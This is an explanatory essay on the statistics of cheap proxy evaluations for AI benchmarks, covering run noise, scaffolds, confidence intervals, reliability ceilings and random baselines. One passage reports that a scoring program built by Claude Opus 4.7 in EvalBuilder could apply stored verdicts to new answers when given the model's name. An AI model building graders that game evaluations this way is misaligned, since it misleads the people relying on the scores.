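Running an agent on a more powerful machine can raise its score. Anthropic tested six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference between the most and least generous. According to a summary in ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), increasing resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

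Repeating runs on the same machine doesn't average this effect away, and the effect can differ between models. In the tests for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes ran into the time and output limits, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Tighter limits could therefore change which of two models ranks higher. While preparing version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's developers found eight tasks in an earlier version with limits so tight that even the reference solutions didn't always finish. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. To choose the other resources, the developers ran the tasks with a large surplus and then looked for a reasonable setting that didn't change the scores.

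Scores also depend on the scaffold. Conn cites Terminal-Bench 2.1 results in which a different scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8, with the same reasoning setting. If a team collects the reference scores in one scaffold and the proxy scores in another, it can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the proxy or the scaffold.

### How to collect fresh responses

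The builder should finalize everything that can affect a score before the test starts, including the tasks, the prompts, the scoring program, any weights or rescaling formula, and the number of runs. The scoring program should receive the task and the answer but not the model's name, so it can't apply stored verdicts to new answers, as Claude Opus 4.7's program could in EvalBuilder.

All models, both source and held-out, need the same rule for collecting answers. The rule should specify the output limit, the time limit, the machine, the scaffold and which part of the output counts as the answer. If a team lets only one model answer again because its answers look short, the comparison changes because that model has had an extra attempt.

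If a connection breaks or a response arrives empty, the team should repeat the request without looking at any scores. Retrying once only the tasks a model got wrong would lift a model with a 50% chance of success on each task from 50% to 75%. Timeouts and refusals are harder to classify, since they may come from the set-up or from the model's behaviour. Either classification can be defensible, but the team has to choose one beforehand, apply it to every model and report how many answers are missing.

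Repeating the whole collection shows how stable the agreement is, and averaging the runs reduces noise. With four runs, the standard deviation for a 50-task proxy falls from 4.7 points to about 2.3. But a proxy that averages four runs costs four times as much as one that uses a single run. If users will run the proxy once per model, evaluators should calculate the agreement for each run separately and average the results.

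For a subset, the proxy score and the reference score should come from different runs. Two saved runs of the full benchmark are enough. The builder selects the items using the first run, then compares the subset scores from the second run with the full scores from the first. With only one saved run, we can compare the subset with the items left out of it. This removes the errors the two scores would share, but chance effects of the selection remain for the source models, because their answers in that run were used to choose the items.

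Later changes may require the team to collect answers again. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what a change requires.

| Change | What users have to do |
|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources | Run the models again |
| Scoring program | Grade the saved answers again |
| Documentation and other details that leave scores unaffected | Keep the old results |

The second rule is reasonable for correcting faults in an established benchmark but too lenient for testing a proxy. A builder who revises the scoring program after seeing how it ranks the saved answers needs fresh responses to test the new version.

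## How certain is a fidelity estimate, and how much agreement does noise allow?

A fidelity estimate comes from one group of models, one list of items and one set of answers. It would change with other models, other items or a second run, and with only ten models it could change a lot. Noise in the scores also lowers agreement, so even a perfect proxy would not correlate perfectly with the reference.

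### Resampling models, items and answers

The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap. We resample the existing data with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, whose meaning depends on what we resample.

| What we redraw | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Models | Other models of the same kind, on the same items |
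| Items | The same models, on other items of the same kind |
| Answers | The same models, answering the same items again |
| Models and items | Other models of the same kind, on other items |

To redraw answers, we need several saved runs, and we pick one at random for each model and item. If we have only one run, redrawing the items still captures the randomness of the answers, because each item is redrawn with its one answer. But we can't tell how much of the interval's width comes from the items and how much from the answers.

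When we redraw ten models with replacement, an average of 4.5 of the 45 pairs in each new sample compare a model with itself. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in neuroscience and left such pairs out, as they describe in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. We should also leave them out, because counting them as ties would lower the pairwise accuracy.

For a correlation r across n models, there is also a formula, the Fisher transformation:

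interval = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 × c / √(n − b))

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the constants as b = 3 and c = √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman's rho, and b = 4 and c = √0.437 for Kendall's tau. The formula treats the models as a random sample and the correlation as the only thing to estimate.

The formula can give a much wider interval than redrawing the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, cut TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 790 questions to 476 by removing those that most helped a classifier guess the true answer from its wording. The rankings of 14 models on the short and full versions had a rho of 0.915. Redrawing the questions gave an interval from 0.81 to 0.99 for these 14 models. For other models of the same kind, the formula gives 0.69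 to 0.98.

Automatic metrics for summaries are a cheaper substitute for human ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested several kinds of confidence interval for the correlation between the two. They randomly split the summarisation systems and the documents in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

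| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They took 95% as the target and recommended redrawing both. That target is too high because the correlation in the second half also has sampling error. If the two halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval should contain the other half's result only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, redrawing only documents gives intervals that are clearly too narrow, redrawing only systems comes fairly close, and redrawing both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three datasets.

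Schütt and colleagues explain why redrawing both can exaggerate the uncertainty. Part of the variation is noise specific to each combination of model and item, and the simple double bootstrap counts it three times. Their correction combines three bootstrap variances:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from models + variance from items) − variance from both

Suppose the standard deviation of the correlation is 0.10 when we redraw models, 0.07 when we redraw items and 0.13 when we redraw both. The corrected variance is 2 × (0.0100 + 0.0049) − 0.0169 = 0.0129, which gives a standard deviation of 0.114 instead of 0.13.

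Adding more items doesn't make up for having few models. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored the metrics on many more documents. On two datasets, this narrowed the confidence intervals by only 1% and 6% when systems were resampled, and by 14% and 12% when both systems and documents were resampled.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

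Ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs depend on each other. If a proxy ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C, so the third comparison adds no new evidence. A single badly misjudged model can also put all nine of its pairs in the wrong order.

If a proxy ranks n models at random, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

which is 0.25 for ten models. If we flipped m independent coins instead, the standard deviation would be 1/√m, so the 45 pairs are worth about 16 coin flips. The table shows how this changes with the number of models, along with the Fisher interval for an observed rho of 0.8.

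| Models | Pairs | Equivalent coin flips | Standard deviation of tau | 95% interval for rho = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.41 | −0.46 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 45 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 190 | 38 | 0.16 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 105 | 0.10 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

Each additional model adds only a little over two coin flips' worth of evidence, even though the number of model pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

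The models may not be independent either. If a proxy rewards one developer's style of answering, it will probably overrate all of that developer's models. This correlation reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of observations divided by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models classified the same packages. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the effective sample size was only about 1.6 models.

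For a proxy, the relevant correlation is between its errors on related models. If we have four families of three models each and this correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the twelve models count as six independent models. The design-effect formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

Song and colleagues tested their prediction formula for SWE-bench Verified on 14 models from eight developers and found a rho of 0.67, but reported no interval. The Fisher transformation gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.90 if the 14 models are independent. If models from the same developer were so alike that each developer counted as one model, the interval would be −0.16 to 0.94.

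One remedy is to redraw whole families instead of single models. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, gives an example of the effect of grouping, using comparisons that come in sets of six with the same background literature. Redrawing whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than redrawing single comparisons.

But with very few families, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) has only six families of algorithms, so it repeats the analysis leaving out one family at a time. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, uses both approaches to compare 11 models' rankings on multiple-choice and open questions. Rho was 0.964, and redrawing single models gave an interval of 0.77 to 1.00. In a stricter version of the analysis, rho stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 when any one family was left out. The second range is narrower because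 it isn't a confidence interval and shows only that no single family is responsible for the agreement.

### Could EvalBuilder's best results be luck?

The highest pairwise accuracy that Zhu and colleagues found was 31 of 45 pairs, for Claude Opus 4.7's Terminal-Bench proxy. This is a tau of 17/45 = 0.38, about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. A random ranking of ten models would get at least 31 pairs right 7.8% of the time (282,578 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings). Treating the pairs as 45 independent coin flips would give 0.8%, about a tenth of the correct figure. The proxy would have needed 33 correct pairs to bring the exact probability below 5%.

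The Fisher interval for this tau runs from −0.13 to 0.73, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 43% and 86%. The proxy could therefore be useless or fairly good.

The highest rank correlation was 0.588, for the same builder's SWE-bench Verified proxy. The constants above give a 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.90, and an older constant (c = √1.06) gives −0.09 to 0.89. About 4% of random rankings would have a correlation at least this high. That 4% counts only positive correlations, while the interval leaves out 2.5% on each side, so the two results are consistent even though the interval includes zero.

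The 4% was also calculated as if no models tied, but this proxy gave three models the same score. A permutation test can handle ties. We shuffle the actual proxy scores among the models, say 10,000 times, and count how often rho is at least as high as the observed value.

These two results were also the best of several. The table shows the chance that the best of five or ten proxies would do this well if each ranked the models independently and at random.

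| Result | One proxy | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 of 45 pairs | 7.8% | 33% | 56% |
| Rho of 0.588 | 4% | 18% | 34% |

Each result was the best among the five proxies for its reference and among all ten. Neither result is convincing evidence that its proxy works better than chance.

If the proxies are similar, picking the best one has a smaller effect. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examine developers who privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best. Depending on how similar the variants are assumed to be, 27 of them require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. EvalBuilder's proxies for one reference all came from the same source models and transcripts, so they may share some errors. If they do, the chance would lie between the values for one proxy and for five.

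Even a very small p-value shows only that a proxy is better than random guessing. For *RehearsalBench*, which had a rho of 0.92 across 12 models, a permutation test gave p = 0.0002. A confidence interval is more informative, and the Fisher transformation gives one of 0.67 to 0.98, entirely above the threshold of 0.6 that the paper had set beforehand. But this interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of models. When the paper left out two of the real company changes, both at US banks, rho fell to 0.73, so the result also depends heavily on which changes are included.

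### How noise limits agreement

Suppose a proxy and a reference measure exactly the same ability, but each score contains some random error. The errors scatter the models in different directions, so the two sets of scores can't correlate perfectly. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of reference × reliability of proxy)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed scores that comes from real differences between models:

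reliability = 1 − (standard deviation of the noise)² / (observed standard deviation)²

If the standard deviation is 0.08 for the models' reference scores and 0.03 for the noise between runs, the reliability of the reference scores is 1 − 0.0009/0.0064 = 0.86. Even a perfect, noiseless proxy would then have an expected correlation with them of only √0.86 = 0.93. If the proxy's reliability is 0.60, the maximum expected correlation falls to √(0.86 × 0.60) = 0.72.

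The ceiling is lower still when models are close together. Suppose the true success rates of a group of coding agents have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise, as estimated earlier from repeated runs, is 1.5 points on the 500 reference tasks and 4.7 points on a 50-task proxy. The reliabilities are then 0.88 and 0.42, so the ceiling on the correlation is 0.61. A correlation of 0.6 on such models could come from an excellent proxy that needs more tasks or runs or, with only ten models, from a bad proxy by chance.

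Noise can't explain every low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy on each MMLU-Pro question, and whether the same questions are affected in different models. The results were noisy, but a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so the models really differed in which questions were affected.

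### Which noise counts?

If the reference is a fixed list of tasks, only variation between runs counts as noise. If the tasks represent a wider domain, variation from the choice of tasks counts too. For rankings, variation from the choice of tasks matters only to the extent that it affects models differently.

In the example with an observed standard deviation of 8 points, suppose rerunning contributes 3 points of noise and the choice of tasks contributes another 4. The total noise is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which lowers reliability from 0.86 to 0.61 and the ceiling on the correlation from 0.93 to 0.78. A noise-free proxy that correlated at 0.78 with the list could therefore measure the domain perfectly, even though it would not fully reproduce the list's results.

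For agents, the scaffold can matter even more than the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of scaffold. At those two extremes, even a perfect measure of the models could reach an agreement of only about 0.38 and 0.92 with the model rankings.

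Their formula for one benchmark shows why adding tasks may not help:

reliability = M / [M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk)]

M is the variance of the real differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. E is the remaining noise, n is the number of tasks and k is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n, so if M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.67, however many tasks we add.

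The lowest reliability for models was on Online Mind2Web, where adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because most benchmarks have results from only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well one scaffold's ranking of the models matches another's. On Online Mind2Web, that reliability was 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

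### Estimating the ceiling

The most direct way to estimate how much agreement noise allows is to run the reference evaluation twice on the same models. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the reliability of a single run, and its square root is the highest correlation with a single run that a noise-free proxy can be expected to reach. This method counts only the variation between runs, so it suits a fixed list of tasks.

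Rerunning only part of the reference is cheaper. If we rerun 100 of 500 tasks for every model and 22% of the results change, the noise in the full score is about 1.5 points, by the same calculation as for the coding agents. We can then calculate the reliability from this noise and the spread of the models' scores.

When the tasks stand for a wider domain, we can split them into two random halves, score every model on each half and correlate the results. Each half is noisier than the whole, so we apply the Spearman–Brown correction to the correlation r:

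reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.70, the full list has a reliability of 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.91. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier. For a fixed list, this method usually underestimates the ceiling because it counts differences between tasks as noise.

The ceiling for a noise-free prediction of one half of a sample is the square root of the correlation between the two halves. This is higher than the correlation itself, because both halves have sampling noise and the prediction has none. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares language models' predictions with a survey of people. For differences between ideological groups, two random halves of the respondents had a correlation of only 0.35, so the ceiling was √0.35 ≈ 0.59. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with half of the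 respondents. According to the paper, the square-root formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

### The risks of correcting for noise

We can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. When reliability is low, this correction can give impossible values. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.55 and the reliabilities are 0.86 and 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.55 / √(0.86 × 0.30) = 1.08. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), correcting the correlation between two measures of how hard images are to learn gave values above 1 or below −1 for 70 of 100 image classes. The paper proposes a more cautious version that corrects only if both reliabilities are statistically significant, uses the upper end of their confidence intervals, and limits the size of the correction.

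The ceiling can be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' judgments with workers' ratings of AI output in different occupations. Ratings from random halves of the workers had a correlation of only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of 0.30. But the interval for that correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be from 0.14 to 0.40. An observed correlation can also exceed an estimated ceiling by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out.

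The formula also doesn't apply to a subset scored on the same answers as the full benchmark, because of the part-whole problem. The observed correlation can then be well above the ceiling, and the correction would inflate it further.

Even a sound correction estimates only how well the proxy and the reference would agree without noise in either. Most users want to know how well the two agree with noise included, because running a 50-task proxy once still gives a noisy result. A report should therefore give the uncorrected correlation first.

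### Is one proxy better than another?

Two proxies tested on the same models against the same reference tend to do well or badly together, because they face the same easy and hard comparisons. To compare them, we should therefore resample the models, calculate both correlations on each new sample and record the difference. Suppose each correlation has a standard deviation of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.063, compared with 0.141 if we ignored the pairing. Overlapping intervals for the two correlations therefore don't prove that the proxies are equally good.

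Alternatively, we can use a permutation test. We put the two proxies' scores on the same scale, randomly swap them for some of the models, and see how often the difference in correlation is at least as large as the observed one. With ten models, there are only 1,024 ways to swap the scores, so a computer can try them all. If both proxies score the same items, we can swap the scores for each item separately. In a simulation with 16 summarisation systems, Deutsch and colleagues compared a metric with a deliberately worse copy that ignored some of the words. Swapping scores for individual summaries detected the difference more often than a paired bootstrap, which almost never detected it in the systems' average scores.

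A large difference in tau can come from very few pairs. Hardy and colleagues compared two ways of combining the nine leaderboard benchmarks into one score. For seven models that also had Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, tau with those results was 0.81 for their adjusted score and 0.52 for the plain average. Seven models form 21 pairs, so the adjusted score ordered 19 pairs the same way as Terminal-Bench, and the plain average ordered 16. The adjusted score also did better on three other benchmarks, but the paper reports no paired test of the differences.

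The opposite mistake is to treat repeated draws from the same data as new evidence. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compared ways of choosing a few datasets that rank models like a full collection. For recommender systems, the study had 30 datasets and nine models. Gusev and Zaytsev ran 200 trials, each on a random 24 of the datasets, and tested whether one method's advantage over random selection was consistent across trials. The p-value for ranking error was below 10⁻¹⁹, although the advantage was about the size of the variation between trials. Any two trials shared at least 18 datasets, so the 200 results weren't independent. Running 2,000 trials would have made the p-value smaller without adding any datasets or models.

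### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between a cheap proxy and a more expensive one doesn't show that the cheap one is as good, because a test with very few models will rarely find a significant difference. *CellChain* (2026), another biology benchmark, says of its own results that an interval containing zero is not evidence of equivalence.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter to the user. The builder has to set it before seeing the results. The proxies count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test has two parts, one for each side of the margin, each at the 5% level.)

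Suppose the cheap proxy orders 84% of pairs correctly, the expensive one orders 86% correctly, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. With 20 models, resampling the models gives a standard error of 4 points for the difference. The 90% interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 4, or −8.6 to 4.6 points. This interval includes zero, so the proxies aren't significantly different, but it also extends below −5, so they haven't been shown to be equivalent. If the true difference is 2 points, the builder would need about 220 models for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

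It is easier to show that a proxy's average score matches the reference. Suppose 12 models score 1 point higher on the proxy on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error is 2.5/√12 = 0.72, and the 90% interval is −0.3 to 2.3 points, using the t distribution because there are few models. If the user's margin is 3 points, the average scores are equivalent because the whole interval falls within it. With 100 models and the same average and spread, the interval would be 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the difference would be statistically significant but the average scores would still be equivalent for this user. Neither result rules out larger errors for individual models.

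Users usually care most that ranking agreement isn't too low, so a one-sided test is enough. The builder sets a minimum beforehand and checks that the lower end of the 90% interval is above it. Using the Fisher transformation, a proxy tested on ten independent models would have to order about 41 of the 45 pairs (91%) correctly to show that its pairwise accuracy exceeds 80%, a tau of 0.6. With 20 models, about 166 of 190 pairs (87%) would be enough.

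## Does a constructed proxy beat a random sample of the same cost?

A constructed proxy often does no better than a random sample of the same size, so high agreement with the reference can't show that the construction method works. For example, Kjorvezir and colleagues selected 284 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which ranked 66 models with a rank correlation of 0.985 with the full set, but random subsets of the same size averaged 0.992.

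### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is a random subset with as many items as the proxy. A single draw may be lucky, so it is best to draw about 1,000 subsets and count how many agree with the reference better than the proxy does. If the proxy is itself a subset and all scores come from the same saved run, this comparison also removes most of the part-whole problem, because the answers shared with the reference inflate both correlations by a similar amount. The difference between the correlations is therefore still informative.

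Equal size doesn't guarantee equal cost. The selected items may be longer than average, and building the proxy may require running many source models. Suppose building costs B, m new models will take the proxy, and each run costs q. If an average reference item costs c, the same money buys a random subset of

n = (B/m + q) / c

items per model. With B = $2,000, 40 models and a 100-item proxy at $1 per item, n is 150. The standard error of 150 random items is 18% smaller than that of 100, so the construction method has to reduce the error by more than 18% to be worthwhile.

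The third baseline is a prediction from published scores. Strong models do well on most benchmarks, so ranking models by their average score may put many pairs in the right order. A proxy is worth running only if it improves on this ranking.

### Selecting questions by meaning

Kjorvezir and colleagues turn each question into a vector that represents its meaning, link any two questions whose vectors are close, and search for the largest set of questions with no links between them. The method needs no model results. They compared their recommended version with 1,000 random subsets of the same size.

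| Benchmark | Questions kept | Correlation, selected | Correlation, random average | Random, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

The selected subset never beat the random average, and on MMLU-Pro it did worse than at least 95% of random draws. As on Omni-MATH, its score error was larger on the other three benchmarks (2.7 to 4.8 points, against 1.5 to 3.0 for random subsets). Of the 2,558 versions tested, the median one agreed with the full ranking better than only about 16% of random subsets of its size.

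A likely reason is that questions with similar meanings aren't interchangeable. On GPQA, a model had the same result on a discarded question and its nearest retained neighbour 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for unrelated questions matched on subject and difficulty.

The method does cover subjects more evenly. Its subsets were more balanced than 96% of random ones on GPQA, 92% on MMLU-Pro and over 99% on Omni-MATH. On MMLU-Pro, mathematics fell from 12.5% of questions to about 6%, while biology rose from 5.9% to about 12%. Even coverage is useful for someone who wants every subject to count, but it moves the subset's subject mix away from that of the reference, which weights subjects unequally. Where questions have subject labels, drawing the same number from each subject achieves this balance directly, and such samples ranked the models at least as well as the method's subsets did.

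Kjorvezir and colleagues also emphasise that their method gives nearly the same ranking with different random seeds. This isn't much of an advantage over random sampling, because a team can draw one random subset, publish it and use it for every model.

### Selecting whole datasets

Some evaluations consist of many datasets, and the cheaper version keeps only a few. Gusev and Zaytsev describe each dataset by features such as its size or the shape of its data, then compare several ways of choosing a varied subset. One is farthest-first selection, which starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. The table shows averages over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, calculated from the paper's totals. Rank error is the average change in a model's mean rank.

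| Field | Datasets, models | Correlation, random | Correlation, best selection | Rank error, random | Rank error, best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 112, 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| Text embeddings | 57, 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Recommender systems | 30, 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Selection helped for time series and text embeddings, mostly with ten datasets or fewer. For recommender systems, the rank error fell slightly, but no method had a better correlation than random choice. Gusev and Zaytsev attribute the difference to the dataset descriptions, which are poor predictors of how recommender models will rank. In a simulation that supports this explanation, farthest-first selection raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.97 with ideal descriptions, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 with uninformative ones.

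The gains are probably somewhat smaller than they appear in the table, because it lists each method with the type of description that worked best for it, and there was no such choice to make for random selection. The study also compares selections with equal numbers of datasets, which may differ in cost.

A better overall ranking didn't always help to find the best model. For text embeddings, farthest-first selection had the highest rank correlation but a lower mean reciprocal rank than random selection (0.44 against 0.64). Mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top the best model appears, and a perfect score is 1.

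### A subset made for a different purpose

Namjoo and colleagues made their 476-question version of TruthfulQA to remove giveaway wording, not to save money. Its rank correlation with the full test was 0.915, while 50 random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961 ± 0.034. Only 8% of those subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned version. Another comparison used just ten random subsets and got an average of 0.945, which shows why a baseline needs many draws.

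With 14 models, this is weak evidence that cleaning changed the ranking more than random removal would. A milder version with 536 questions agreed slightly better than random subsets (0.976 against 0.964), while another with 588 questions agreed less well (0.947 against 0.971).

Lower agreement isn't necessarily a fault here, because some models may have gotten part of their original score from the wording of the answers. A simple classifier that saw only the answers identified the true ones 69% of the time in the full test and in random subsets, but only 52% of the time in the cleaned version. The random baseline is useful even when the goal isn't to reproduce the full test's results, because it shows how much change to expect from shortening alone.

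### How PACE predicts agent results from cheap questions

PACE, the method of Song and colleagues, predicts scores on four agent benchmarks from questions in 19 cheap ones. Besides GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, the targets are SWE-bench Multimodal (software issues with images) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs). For each target, the method works as follows:

1. For every candidate question, calculate the rank correlation between the source models' results on it and their scores on the target. The sign doesn't matter, so a question that stronger agents tend to fail can also qualify.
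2. Put the questions with the strongest correlations on a "local" list.
3. Find the few main patterns in which models differ across the whole pool, using singular value decomposition. Multiply each question's weight in these patterns by the size of its correlation, and put the highest results on a "global" list.
4. Select 100 questions in total from the two lists.
5. Fit a regression for each list and blend the two predictions. A separate logistic regression predicts which of two models is better.

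Selecting questions one at a time, as PACE does, limits overfitting. Song and colleagues compared PACE with lasso and ridge regression, which select questions and fit weights together. Lasso's average error was 0.5 points on the models used to fit it but 5.7 points on models left out. Ridge's error rose from 0.8 to 5.2 points, and PACE's from 2.9 to 3.8.

The results come from 14 models, each predicted from the other 13.

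| Target | Mean absolute error | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84% |

Song and colleagues also tested random subsets of the agent tasks and found that these cost roughly 100 times as much for the same quality. This is plausible. For a model that solves 75% of SWE-bench Verified, a random subset needs about 180 tasks to get an average error of 2.1 points, according to sampling theory. At $1.19 per task, that costs about $210, compared with about a dollar for 100 cheap questions.

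### How much can 14 models show?

The test is fair in one respect, because the held-out model plays no part in choosing the questions. This matters because, with 44,238 questions and 13 source models, a few hundred questions could have a correlation with the target beyond ±0.7 by chance, even if none were related to it.

The positive correlations are also slightly better evidence than they look. Leaving out a strong model lowers the average of the others, so using that average to predict each left-out model's score would give a correlation of −1.

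However, 14 models leave a lot of uncertainty. For a single target with 84% of pairs in the right order, the Fisher transformation gives an interval of about 70% to 92%, even if we treat the models as independent. Eleven of the 14 come from the same developer as another model in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so leaving out one model at a time mostly tests the proxy on new versions of familiar model families. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models unlike those used to build the proxy.

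Every tested pair contains the held-out model and one of the 13 source models, so the 84% does not cover comparisons between two new models.

The error on SWE-bench Verified is small partly because the scores there span a narrow range. With a Pearson correlation of 0.61, even the best straight-line adjustment would reduce the root mean squared error by only 21% compared with always guessing the average score.

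The results also seem sensitive to how the regression is fit. To account for noise in the target scores, Song and colleagues fit the regression to many resampled versions of them, which raised the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified from 0.39 to 0.67. In ordinary least squares, resampling should change almost nothing, because many copies of the same answers with slightly different targets give the same weights as one copy with the average target. With a penalty on large weights, the extra copies weaken the penalty's effect, which may explain some of the improvement.

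PACE doesn't compare its selected questions with 100 random questions from the same 19 benchmarks, using the same regression, so we can't tell how much the selection contributes. With 25 selected questions, PACE had an average rank correlation of 0.83 and an error of 4.0 points, about as good as with 100. This could mean that the selection is very efficient, or that a rough measure of general ability is enough.

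### Predicting from published scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos test how far published scores alone can go. After putting the scores on a common scale, their predictor, BenchPress, calculates

predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + correction

The model offset shows how far the model's known scores are above or below average. The correction is the sum of two terms, each a number for the model times a number for the benchmark, so it can represent a model that is unusually good at one type of task.

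BenchPress recovered the models' published scores from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.9 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. With a cheaper set of five, the median error was 4.6 points.

Both figures are optimistic for a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table they measured the error on, and they count the scores on those five as predictions with zero error. They warn that the result doesn't show how well a fixed set of five would work elsewhere.

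They also ran a more realistic test with 27 models, predicting each new model's scores using only older models and a few of its own scores, chosen at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Known scores again count as zero error, which exaggerates the improvement. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median over all 25 is roughly the 17th percentile of the 15 real prediction errors.

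BenchPress orders models more accurately when their scores are far apart. In a test that hid half of each model's scores, it ordered 84% of all pairs correctly, and 92% of pairs at least 5 points apart. These figures imply an accuracy of only about 56% for closer pairs, though this is a rough estimate because the published percentages are medians over benchmarks. Published scores can therefore often replace an evaluation that compares models with very different scores, but they help little when the scores are close.

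### What is gained over knowing a model's general level?

A single number per model explains most of the differences in these scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that one factor explained 78% to 90% of the variance between models in four smaller tables without missing scores, each with 6 to 42 models. Adding a second factor raised this to 91% to 98%. The first factor is essentially general ability, since all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction and it ranks models much as their average scores do (rank correlation 0.89). The second mainly separates long-document and coding tasks from web research and competition mathematics.

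The second factor is less clearly useful for new models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the newest 17 models, two factors still gave the smallest error on the transformed scale that BenchPress uses, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on the original scores.

A builder can measure what a proxy adds by first predicting the reference from the models' average published scores, then adding the proxy's score to the regression. Suppose general level has a correlation of 0.80 with the reference, the proxy has 0.85, and the two have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. General level alone explains 0.80² = 64% of the variance in the reference scores. Both together explain

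(0.80² + 0.85² − 2 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 73%

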